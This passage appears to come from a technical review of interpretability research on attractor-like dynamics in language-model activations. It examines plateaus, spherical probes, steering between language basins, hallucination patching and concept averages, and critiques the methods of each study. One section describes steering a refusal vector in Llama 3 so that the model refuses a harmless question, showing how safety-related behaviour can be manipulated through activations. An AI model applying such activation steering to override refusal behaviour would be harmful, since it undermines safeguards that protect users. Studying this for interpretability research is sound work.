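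Suppose the two directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂ when used alone, and a mixture breaks it at α. The angle φ sets the proportions of the mixture, with 0° for only the first direction and 90° for only the second. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The resulting curve is a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 20° when p = 2. The mixture breaks it at about 21° when p = 2.3, about 23° when p = 3, and about 29° as p approaches infinity.

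| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (average difference between texts that differ in one concept) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO (optimised for a large effect on later layers) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
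| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions covered concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Directions from randomly paired texts are the most demanding control because they are also differences between real activations, lacking only a shared concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes of layer, threshold and measure.

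The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their candidate directions match the model's true features imperfectly, which would pull p towards 2. They tested this in a two-layer toy denoising network whose true features they knew. With the true directions, p was 3 to 3.4. With directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it fell to 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as in the language models.

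This check shows that the method can detect error correction, but not that language models use the same kind. The toy network's neurons compute tanh³, which suppresses small inputs by design, so an input of 0.1 gives about 0.001. The researchers rely little on the exact values. They also report from preliminary work that searching for directions with a high p finds some that do not otherwise behave like features.

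The reader's objection does not fully explain the result. If later layers responded in proportion to each feature reading, the squared effects of the readings would add up, and p would normally be 2. A higher p suggests a threshold or some other nonlinearity that makes later layers respond differently to the candidate features than to their mixtures.

A proportional response could still produce the same result if the two directions' effects on the later layer partly cancelled. A cosine similarity of −0.09 between the effects would delay an equal mixture's exit from the plateau as much as p = 2.3 does. To explain the average, this cancellation would have to be common across hundreds of pairs. Reversing one direction in each pair would test for it, because effects that had cancelled would then reinforce each other and the mixture would leave the plateau early.

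The toy network also shows that a high p can occur without attractor dynamics. It processes its input once, in two layers, and has no dynamics in which a state could settle, yet its p is higher than any of the language models' averages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether plateaus in language models reflect error correction, broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that moves activations back towards a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie.

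### A classifier with the same curves

Sharpening from layer to layer looks like a state settling into one of two attractors. The bistable rule x′ = tanh(2x) illustrates this. In this example, A and B are the rule's two stable states, and each layer applies the rule once. The table shows the relative distance d, which measures how far a state has moved from A to B.

| At the start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
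|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 83% | 99% |
| 75% | 89% | 97% | 99.9% |

Now suppose that each layer also multiplies its output by −10, and that the next layer's weights compensate for this. Every state, including the two endpoints, then moves at every layer. The distance between two states close to A grows by a factor of about 1.7 per layer, because the tenfold growth outweighs the rule's contraction. But every number in the table stays the same, because relative distance doesn't depend on the scale or on where the endpoints are. A network can therefore produce flat plateaus and a sharpening boundary without having fixed points or bringing nearby states closer together.

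Real residual streams grow far more slowly than this, so distances on real plateaus may well shrink. Plotting both ‖x − A‖ and the relative distance at each layer would show whether they do.

The increase in sharpness with depth also follows from stacking layers. The steepnesses of successive layers multiply, so if each of 36 layers stretched the region around the boundary by only 10% relative to the distance between A and B, the final curve would be 31 times as steep there. The layer-by-layer measurements rule out a jump that arises only when the model converts its last activation into probabilities. They show that many layers contribute, but not that these layers all pull towards the same place.

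Ordinary image classifiers behave similarly. In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) trained feedforward networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and telling cats from dogs. They then showed the networks series of images that changed gradually from one category to another, and measured the distance between responses to neighbouring images. Responses changed little within a category and a lot near the boundary, and this contrast was stronger in deeper layers. The networks showed this pattern even though they have no state that settles over time.

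Their theory explains why training has this effect. An efficient code for categories minimises the average of F_cat/F_code, where F_cat measures how quickly the probability of each category changes with the input, and F_code measures how sensitive the network's activity is to the input. F_cat is large near a boundary between categories, so raising F_code there reduces the average most. Inside a category, the probabilities change little, so extra sensitivity is of little use. A language model also sorts inputs, by their likely next token, so the same argument gives a reason to expect plateaus around texts with similar continuations.

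Clusters that tighten with depth are even weaker evidence. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that the spread within each class, relative to the spread between classes, falls steadily from layer to layer in trained networks, including linear ones. A linear network turns a straight path between two inputs into a straight path between two outputs, so it can have tight clusters but no plateaus. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) describes clusters tightening over tens of layers even in networks trained on unlabelled images of digits.

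The format of the input could also contribute to the flat regions. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) contrasts boundaries that come from learning categories with boundaries that come from discontinuities in the input itself. Tokens are discrete, so training never includes an input halfway between "mist" and "dust". The nearly straight curves in untrained models show that learning matters, but not whether a model learns its boundaries from the meanings of texts or from the gaps between tokens.

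## Error-correcting basins and steering between them

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues propose that a transformer's layers funnel activations towards a set of "attracting basins". This is a stronger claim than that activations lie on a plateau, where later layers respond weakly to a small disturbance but need not move the disturbed activation anywhere in particular. Attracting basins would explain why a model usually goes on writing coherent text after someone adds a steering vector to its activations. They tested the idea in two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and in OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

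### A circle of activations

Their main tool is a spherical probe. They take an activation x, choose a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and draw the circle

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The circle passes through x at 0°, through a vector containing nothing of x at 90°, and through −x at 180°. They feed every point into a block f of one or more layers and study the closed curve that comes out, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). With two directions instead of one, the circle becomes a sphere.

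Norm growth, ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖, is the factor by which the block lengthens a vector. Speed is the length of dη/dθ, or how far the output moves per unit of angle. Where speed is low, the block packs neighbouring points more tightly than elsewhere on the circle. Straight lines worked less well as probes because they extend to very long vectors. In models that normalise the update, the layers add nearly the same vector to all of these long vectors.

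In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the text, leaving only the beginning-of-sequence token, an identical marker at the start of every text. The activation could then draw only on itself and that token. They kept the token because without it the remaining position can acquire an enormous norm.

### Natural and synthetic activations

The experiment compared natural activations, taken from random positions in real documents, with three kinds of synthetic ones. Norm-matched activations point in random directions but have realistic lengths. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but breaks the relationships between coordinates. Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so they also preserve the correlations between pairs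 of coordinates.

Norm growth was modest around natural activations and much higher farther around the circle. Finlayson and colleagues call this dip a norm-growth basin and found it in the intermediate layers of all the models, with or without the surrounding text. Shuffled and Gaussian activations were also in the dip, but natural ones were often on a small peak within it. As a result, natural activations generally got longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones got shorter at many layers.

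Such shortening is unlikely to happen by chance. If a layer adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation, the result is shorter than the original only when their cosine similarity is below −0.1. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so the layers were almost certainly removing part of the synthetic activation.

Finlayson and colleagues used a simple threshold on norm growth to tell natural from Gaussian activations. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen Gaussian one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the best layer of each model, the AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. The medians over the 13 to 15 layers they list for each model are lower, at 0.83, 0.90 and 0.93, and in the last of those layers the AUROC falls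 to 0.48, 0.56 and 0.74.

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations at various layers and found that their norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations over the next layers. In one example from Llama, a norm-matched vector moved almost immediately into a norm-growth dip, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small peak where natural activations are found. They interpret this as error correction that moves synthetic activations into more natural regions.

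Growth of the stream could produce some of the same drift by diluting the synthetic part. The shortening shows that layers also remove some of the synthetic part, but this might be due to the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. That opposition isn't specific to errors, because it affects nearly all tokens of ordinary text, most strongly punctuation and numbers. Two vectors can also have the same norm growth and be far apart, so measuring the distance from each synthetic activation to its nearest natural neighbours at each layer would test the drift more directly.

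### Barriers between pairs

Natural activations also sat in a dip in speed, with peaks at about 90° on either side. Synthetic activations had similar dips, and the speed profiles did not differ significantly through a single layer. When the circle passed through two activations and the block had several layers, speed rose to a barrier and fell again between two natural activations, while two synthetic activations generally shared one dip.

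In 128 new pairs of each kind, barrier height distinguished natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen, 0.963 in Llama and 0.984 in OLMo. It distinguished natural pairs from shuffled pairs with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.996. Spheres drawn through three natural activations in OLMo had several low-speed regions close together in one hemisphere.

A speed barrier means the block stretches the space between two activations, as image classifiers do near the boundaries between categories. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found such stretching in deep networks trained to classify images, and area expansion even in a network trained without labels. They also derived how very wide, shallow networks with random weights stretch their inputs. Their formula gives the same speed everywhere on a circle centred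 on the origin, so in such a network an uneven profile would have to come from training. Finlayson and colleagues cite this work as earlier evidence of error correction, but such stretching can occur without a resting state. Farid describes similar ridges of strong stretching between classes in other trained classifiers.

There may be no barriers between synthetic activations because training teaches the layers to separate texts that call for different next tokens, but not vectors that text never produces. The same explanation was suggested earlier for plateaus. A useful control would be to test pairs of natural activations that lead to nearly the same prediction. If they have no barrier either, the barriers reflect differences in output rather than whether the activations are natural.

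### Refusal and language

Finlayson and colleagues built a refusal vector for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 from the difference between its average activations after harmful and harmless requests. They mapped how much the layers stretched the space around each token of the model's responses. When the model explained why the sky is blue, every response token lay in a low-expansion region, and many had a second, shallower region in the refusal direction. When it refused to help poison someone, many tokens showed the reverse arrangement.

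They next steered only the activation at the first token of the response to the harmless question, moving it to the speed minimum on the refusal side. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens also tended to lie on the refusal side, though they hadn't been steered. Researchers usually steer more weakly, at every token of the request and the response.

This resembles the trials in which a brief disturbance switched the mouse premotor cortex to its other endpoint, because in both cases the effect outlasted the disturbance. But in the model, the steered position and the words of refusal that follow it stay in the context as a tuned input. The basin describes what happens to one activation over several layers, so it cannot explain why the effect persists over many generated tokens. An easy control would be to give the unsteered model the same first word and see whether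 it also goes on to refuse.

The language experiments are more systematic. Finlayson and colleagues averaged layer-16 activations from Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. In Llama's layers 16–19, activations from each language occupied a separate low-expansion region. The English region was the largest, perhaps because English was the main language of the training data.

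They then moved single activations around the circle from English towards Chinese, with the text removed, and recorded the model's most likely next token. The model produced English tokens in one dip and Chinese tokens in the other. Llama has about a dozen more layers after the measured block, so the separation lasts long enough to affect the final prediction.

### Adaptive steering

If steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, a fixed strength will sometimes undershoot or overshoot the target. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each activation separately. Their method finds the dip that contains the activation and steers to the deepest speed minimum in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged.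 If there is no other minimum, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, it uses a fixed strength.

They compared this with the plain difference between the language averages and with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. An "oracle" that picked the best strength for each test activation gave an upper bound. The test sets were 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from the wider web. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or in another script. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

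| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On web text, adaptive steering cut non-Chinese tokens from 8.18% to 6.61%, which closed 37% of the gap between the tuned fixed strength and the oracle. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned, it closed only 9%. All the differences were statistically significant. The larger gain on web text suggests that the position of a speed minimum carries over to new kinds of text better than a fixed strength does.

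Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the basins play an active role in the model's computation. Their experiment shows that moving an activation to a speed minimum changes the output, and that the minimum predicts well how far to move it. But they varied only the strength of the push and did not change the geometry, so the basin may mark where to move the activation without causing the Chinese output.

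The best steering strength also varies between contexts in a model with no layers that could correct errors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a model that assigns each context a vector and computes predictions from it with a single linear map. They proved that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that the strength at which it peaks depends on the context. Choosing the strength case by case should therefore help whether or not a model has basins, provided the rule for choosing it finds roughly the right value.

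Part of the gain might also come from leaving some activations alone. Earlier methods, including the one in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025), already choose when and how strongly to steer, but Finlayson and colleagues compared their method only with fixed strengths and the oracle. Some of the gain might also arise because a fixed vector turns short activations more than long ones. A vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns it by 45° if the activation has length 10, but by only 27° if it has length 20. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that restores the original length after steering, so that only the direction changes. Combining this with one tuned angle for all tokens would show how much of the gain needs basins. The effect of length may be small, because lengths vary little between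 inputs at a given layer.

Researchers could check that each minimum carries information about its own token by shuffling the adaptive strengths among the test tokens. To test whether the switch to Chinese depends on the basin, they could freeze the MLP outputs in layers 16–19 at their average along the circle, as others did to remove plateaus in GPT-2 Large. If the output still switched at the same angle, the basin in those layers would be unnecessary for the switch.

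### Removed text and relative speed

Removing the text is the strongest part of the design. In the Llama grid experiment, attention to undisturbed tokens could have restored the original signal. In this experiment, the only other position holds the same marker for every text, so it cannot favour English over Chinese or one document over another. Khona and Fiete treat the removal of tuned input as the decisive condition for an attractor, and this design comes close to meeting it.

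Their criterion also requires the states to persist after the input is gone, but states in a transformer can easily persist without attraction. If the layers added nothing to the stream, any two different activations, such as an English and a Chinese one, would stay apart through every layer. An attractor must also bring nearby states together.

A dip in speed doesn't establish that a block brings neighbouring activations closer together, because the dip is relative to the rest of the circle. Suppose one block multiplies small distances by 0.5 in the dip and by 2 at the barrier, and another multiplies them by 1.5 in the dip and by 6 at the barrier. Both have barriers four times as high as their dips, but only the first brings neighbouring activations closer together in the dip. The input moves round the circle at ‖x‖ per radian, so speed divided by ‖x‖ gives the absolute stretching factor,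 and a value below 1 means contraction along the circle.

But the factor has to be below 1 in every direction, and a circle tests only one. The sphere maps show changes in area, which can also be misleading. A block that stretches one direction threefold and shrinks the other to a fifth reduces the area to 60% of its original size, but it still pushes states apart along the stretched direction, as a saddle point does.

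Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) had already measured absolute stretching along circles in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. In their networks with random weights, each layer multiplied the squared length of a small disturbance by χ₁ on average. Nearby points converged when χ₁ was below 1 and separated when it was above 1. Poole and colleagues called this separation "transient chaos" because a network stops after a fixed number of layers.

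There is some evidence of absolute contraction in trained models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for single activations with no surrounding text. In layers 5–19 of Llama 3.1 8B, only 17–30% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, so most directions contracted. This range ends with layers 16–19, where Finlayson and colleagues measured the language basins. But even 17% of 4,096 is about 700 expanding directions, and the spectrum expands again from layer 20 onwards. Farid found that training made the layers of another model family, Pythia, stretch disturbances more along their most sensitive directions.

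Small eigenvalues don't guarantee that a disturbance shrinks over a few layers, either. Under the rule x′ = 0.5x + 10y and y′ = 0.5y, both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the state (0, 1) moves to (10, 0.5) in one step. Repeating the rule would eventually shrink the state toward zero, but a transformer applies a different layer at each step, so the same decay isn't guaranteed. Such growth is impossible when the rule's matrix is symmetric, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that Llama's early and middle layers are far from symmetric.

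They also found that a disturbance at Llama's first layer reaches the last layer along only about seven effective directions. Most random disturbances have little component along the few input directions that affect the last layer, so the model can seem robust to them without moving the activation back to where it was.

### Similar activations and graded pushes

Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a continuous surface. In that case, the separate basins between random documents would be a coarse view of something closer to the line of states in the hypothalamus. They took their activations and steering directions from data, and suggest that a search without data might find other basins. Their test for language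 depends on the script of one token, which is a rough measure and doesn't show how long the model would continue in Chinese after the steering stopped.

A more direct test of attraction would be to remove the text, turn an English activation towards Chinese by 5°, 10°, 15° and so on, and record its distance from the undisturbed run at every remaining layer, both in absolute terms and relative to the stream's length. If each language has an attracting state, all the activations that stop short of the barrier should return most of the way to the undisturbed run, and all those that cross it should converge on a common path on the Chinese side. Small pushes in other directions should also fade. A network that merely sorts activations by language would also switch its output at the barrier, but differences between activations on the same side could persist or grow through the last layer.

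## Hallucinations and concepts described as attractor basins

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement from a language model. Models that begin a false answer often continue it, and some researchers attribute this to an attractor in the model's activations. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested this by having a model answer the same prompts many times, then patching activations from wrong answers into right ones and vice versa.

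### One prompt, two answers

Akarlar used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. The 61 prompts included plain factual ones ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"), false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and references to things that don't exist, such as an invented effect in quantum mechanics. The model completed each prompt 20 times with random sampling. A program classed each completion as correct, hallucinated or other by searching it for listed words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as Myanmar's capital and sometimes named Yangon, the country's largest city.

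Comparing true and false answers to the same prompt rules out differences between prompts, a common confound, as an explanation for any difference between the answers' activations.

Akarlar measured the KL divergence between the average next-token probabilities of the correct and hallucinated runs. At step 0, before the model had generated anything, it was zero. At step 1 it ranged from 0.12 to 19.25 and exceeded the chosen threshold of 0.5 for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar concludes that the starting state lies near the boundary between two basins and that the first sampled token sends the run into one of them.

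But that token is also a new input. The runs are identical until they sample different tokens, and from then on the model processes different texts. We should expect a sudden jump from such an input, because no token lies halfway between the beginnings of "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon". When the first token identifies the answer, sorting runs by answer also sorts them by input.

Changing one token can have a large effect inside a model even when the choice of token does not depend on factual knowledge. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) made two versions of each of 300 queries, one with a correct token appended and one with an incorrect token. In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine similarity between the two versions fell to 0.49 about a third of the way through the layers, then rose to 0.94 at the last layer. On neutral queries, which did not test factual knowledge, the similarity still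 fell to 0.59.

A sampled token can also decide the final answer without an attractor. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took answers by GPT-3.5, swapped in likely alternatives at each token and let the model finish the text many times. In one case, the correct answer remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which a hallucinated name became the most likely. Their simplest example is a question about the British head of state, where a model will probably name whoever fits the year it has just written, Queen Elizabeth for 2021 or King Charles for 2024.

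Akarlar describes the dynamics as a map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the same layer one step later. This state excludes the text, so the sampled token is treated as an input even though the model produced it. If the state included the whole text, a basin would be a set of texts, and the natural test would be to change some words and see whether the model returns to its earlier answer. Longer reasoning texts have the same problem, with many more sampled tokens.

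### Peak rates and repeated measurements

For the patching experiment, Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight prompts, for a total of 24 trials per condition. Each patch replaced the residual stream at the newest token, at one layer and one step. "Correction" patches put an activation from a correct run into a hallucinated run, and "corruption" patches did the reverse.

Corruption peaked at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials (95% interval 69.0% to 95.7%). Correction peaked at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials (17.9% to 53.3%). When the model answered the prompts again without a patch, it was correct 10.4% of the time (4.5% to 22.2%). Akarlar interprets the gap between corruption and correction as a sign of a deep hallucination basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

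Each peak is the highest rate among 28 layers. Averaged over the layers, corruption was about 68% and correction about 16%, and the correction average is inside the interval for answering again. If every layer had the same true rate, then with 24 independent trials per layer, the measured corruption rates would vary with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and the correction rates with one of about 7.5. The highest of 28 rates is typically about two standard deviations above the average, which is 87% for corruption and 31% for correction. The observed peaks match these values almost exactly, so there is little evidence that layers 20 and 24 are special.

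Akarlar also measured patching at layer 20 and step 1 in several experiments, with different results.

| Experiment | Correction at layer 20, step 1 | Corruption at layer 20, step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 87.5% (21 of 24) |
| Comparing steps | 29.2% (7 of 24) | 58–67% |
| Patching one to four steps in a row, first result | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 58.3% (14 of 24) |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% (8 of 24) | Not given |

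The last correction figure equals the peak at layer 24, so its layer label may be a mistake. The other figures could differ by chance, since the 95% interval for 3 successes out of 24 is 4.3% to 31.0%. This uncertainty undermines one of Akarlar's main arguments, that a sustained patch corrects a hallucination but a single patch does not. Correction at layer 20 rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, but a different experiment had already given 29.2% with one.

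### The missing baseline for corruption

The 10.4% baseline is the rate of correct answers, so it applies only to correction, and Akarlar gives no matching baseline for corruption. If only 10.4% of fresh answers are correct, up to 89.6% could be hallucinated, so a corruption rate of 87.5% might only reflect how often fresh answers are hallucinated anyway.

The results for individual prompts roughly indicate the missing figure. Across all 27 prompts with both kinds of answer, the model hallucinated in 297 of 540 samples (55%) and was correct in 32%. The eight prompts used for patching were evidently harder, since the model was correct only 10.4% of the time on them. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers averaged 16% correct, and on those the model hallucinated at least 74% of the time, which is higher than the average corruption rate of 68%.

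Akarlar's comparison of steps 0 to 4 provides a more direct check. At step 0, the correct and hallucinated runs have identical activations because only the prompt has been processed, so a patch replaces a vector with a copy of itself. Corruption was still between 58% and 67% at every step. Akarlar takes the similar rates as evidence that a correct run is vulnerable at any time, but the patch at step 0 changed nothing, so the corruption there came only from generating the answer again.

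Suppose each patch only made the model resample its answer, with a 10% chance of being correct and a 75% chance of hallucinating. Correct runs would then become hallucinated 75% of the time, and hallucinated runs would become correct 10% of the time. This large asymmetry would reflect how often the model gives each kind of answer to these prompts, without any pull towards a particular state.

This comparison is less exact at later steps, because part of the correct answer is already in the text and should make a correct ending more likely. Patches at those steps may therefore have done some damage. To measure it, Akarlar could let each correct run continue from the same point with new random sampling, or patch in an activation from another correct run of the same prompt. Akarlar did run the equivalent control for hallucinated runs, where patching in an activation from another hallucinated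 run produced a correct answer 12.5% of the time.

### What a patched activation carries

A reliable asymmetry would still not establish two basins, because restoring a behaviour and breaking it test different things, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An activation is sufficient for a correct answer in a given setting if patching it in restores the answer, and necessary if replacing it breaks the answer, but neither property implies the other.

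They illustrate this with simple circuits. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Corrupting either one always breaks a correct answer, but repairing only one never fixes an answer in which both are wrong. This asymmetry arises even though the circuit has no dynamics. If either component were enough by itself, the asymmetry would be reversed.

The position of a threshold can have the same effect. In the driven rule x′ = 0.5x + u, each input gives only one resting state, which is 1 for u = 0.5 and −1 for u = −0.5. If we count an answer as correct whenever x is above 0.5, lowering x by 1 from the upper state changes the answer, but raising it by 1 from the lower state does not.

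Patching a vector from one run into another also transfers part of the first run's input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, when the earlier text is known, a position's hidden state almost surely identifies the token at that position. The paper uses this to reconstruct texts by trying each possible token until one gives the observed state. A vector from a run that began "Yangon" therefore carries the information that its run had a different first token.

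The original token also remains in the text, so the layers below the patch still process it, and later positions can attend to what those layers computed. A hallucinated run may therefore return to its false answer after one patch because the beginning of that answer is still in its context. Patching several steps in a row replaces more of this information, so correction should become more likely with longer windows whether or not there is an attractor. Making the correct and hallucinated runs continue from the same token would distinguish the two explanations.

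In a preliminary experiment, Akarlar found a direction that distinguished hallucinated runs and removed it from the activations. The signal came back within two or three steps. Akarlar attributes this to layers restoring the run to its attractor, but attention to the false words already in the context could also bring the signal back.

Activations from a correct run of the same prompt corrected 8 of 24 trials, compared with 5 of 48 when the model answered again (p = 0.025). This is the best evidence that the patches did anything specific. Activations from correct runs of other prompts corrected 12.5%, and the evidence for a difference from that control was weaker (p = 0.056). Akarlar did not adjust for having tested 28 layers, and recommends repeating the experiment with at least 100 trials per condition and layers chosen in advance. If the difference held up, it would show that an early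 token's activation carries information about a particular answer that later tokens use. This could be useful for correcting a model early in its answer, but we would expect the same from an input.

### Groups of prompts

Akarlar also looked for basins in the activations at step 0, before any sampling. A linear model used these activations to predict how often the language model would hallucinate on each prompt. The correlation was 0.776 at layer 15, but it was already 0.621 at layer 0, before most of the network's computation. It largely disappeared within types of prompt, which indicates that the activations mainly reflected the prompt's type. The correlation was −0.05 for invented entities and −0.20 for false premises, and only plain factual prompts showed a possible link, at 0.45 (p = 0.066).

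Sorting the activations into five clusters gave a similar result. One cluster contained 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts and no other prompts. Akarlar calls it the "saddle" cluster because the model hallucinated on these prompts at an intermediate rate, 46% on average. But a hallucination rate does not measure whether anything attracts or repels the activations. A model might accept a false premise or object to it, so mixed answers are unsurprising.

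### The average of a concept

Two other studies locate attractors by averaging activations. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) define a concept's attractor as the average hidden state of a set of prompts about that concept. They choose the layer where the averages of different concepts are farthest apart relative to the spread within each concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 24 for fictional worlds such as Harry Potter and Narnia and layer 19 for programming languages.

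The averages represent their subjects. When Chytas and Singh passed the Harry Potter average through the model's output step, the top tokens included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. But any set of activations has an average, and averages of different topics can lie far apart without attracting anything. Choosing the layer with the best separation also makes clusters likely to appear. If that layer is in the middle of the network, the separation declines afterwards, whereas an attractor should keep its states once they arrive.

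To explain the clusters, Chytas and Singh propose that the layers work like an iterated function system, a set of contractions applied repeatedly to a set of points. The process converges to the same final set, called the attractor, whatever points it starts from. Their simplest version has only one map, φ(x) = Mx + t, where M is a matrix and t is a vector. They fit M, t and the number of repetitions k so that k applications of φ turn a concept's layer-0 activations into its activations at the chosen layer.

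The fit requires M to be a contraction, so the fitted map must have an attracting fixed point whether or not the transformer has one. Similarly, the small linear models of brain recordings contained line attractors that the circuits lacked. The transformer's layers also have different weights, while φ applies the same rule repeatedly.

Even a perfect fit would not put the fixed point at the average. Suppose two activations start at 1 and 3 and end at 9 and 10. One application of the contraction φ(x) = 0.5x + 8.5 reproduces this, but repeated applications would take both activations toward its fixed point, 17. The activations have moved closer together, but their average, 9.5, is still far from 17. The average and the fixed point nearly coincide only if the k applications remove almost all of the original differences.

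Chytas and Singh also fit a separate map for each concept, because a single contraction has only one fixed point and could not send Harry Potter prompts to one place and Narnia prompts to another. The concept in the prompt therefore selects the map, as u does in the driven system. Their account is at least as consistent with a network that responds to the subject of its text as with one that has several attractors of its own.

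### Detecting and adding averages

Applications of concept averages work reasonably well. One blocks answers about particular people by comparing the model's activations with a stored average for each person. In a test with invented authors, blocking answers about a tenth of them cut the overlap between the model's responses and the true answers from 97.67 to 19.54 on a 100-point scale, while a score for general usefulness fell only from 62.67 to 61.34. This method requires activations for different authors to be distinguishable, but it would work even if nothing attracted them.

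Other applications change the activations. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16, at every generated token, lowered a toxicity score from 71.60 to 37.66. It also lowered a score for how well the rewritten text matched the reference text, from 73.15 to 61.27. Averages for programming languages let the model translate code from one language to another without being instructed to. In models that describe images, adding the activation from the first step at every later step reduced mentions of objects that were not in the picture.

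These interventions stay on while the model writes, so they are tuned inputs. Chytas and Singh's own equation makes this clear. If a system changes at the rate f(x), they propose to steer it towards a target y by using

dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x)

where λ sets the strength. The added term pulls the state towards y whatever y is. If f(x) were zero, so that the original system had no attractors and every state simply stayed where it was, the steered system would still converge to y. In practice, Chytas and Singh mostly just add or subtract the average, which does not require a pull in the original model either. Their results show that the averages are useful steering vectors, but not that they are attractors.

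### The average of uninformative prompts

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) define a layer's reference state, μ, as the average hidden state over about 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello". A hallucination basin is a ball around μ such that states entering it stay in it through the following layers, and all states inside it give the same predictions whatever the prompt was. The idea is that a model with little information falls back on a default state and produces a generic guess.

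Their first proposition is that the layer map f sends μ at one layer close to μ at the next, with an error that depends on how much the prompts' states vary. They reason that if attention spreads evenly over an uninformative prompt, its average contribution should be close to zero. The proof does not account for what the MLP adds. If the Jacobian's eigenvalues at μ are also smaller than 1 in magnitude, they call μ an approximate attracting fixed point.

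A layer's average state is not a fixed point just because the layer maps it to the next layer's average, since the average may move at every layer. This property is also very common. The next layer's average is the average of the current layer's outputs, and any map of the form x′ = ax + b sends the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs. The table gives two states that follow x′ = 2x + 1.

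| Layer | State A | State B | Average | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Every average maps exactly to the next one, but the average moves and the states separate. The same would hold for a group of prompts about cats or a group of correct answers. A real layer is not linear, so the match is only approximate. It improves when the states in the group are closer together.

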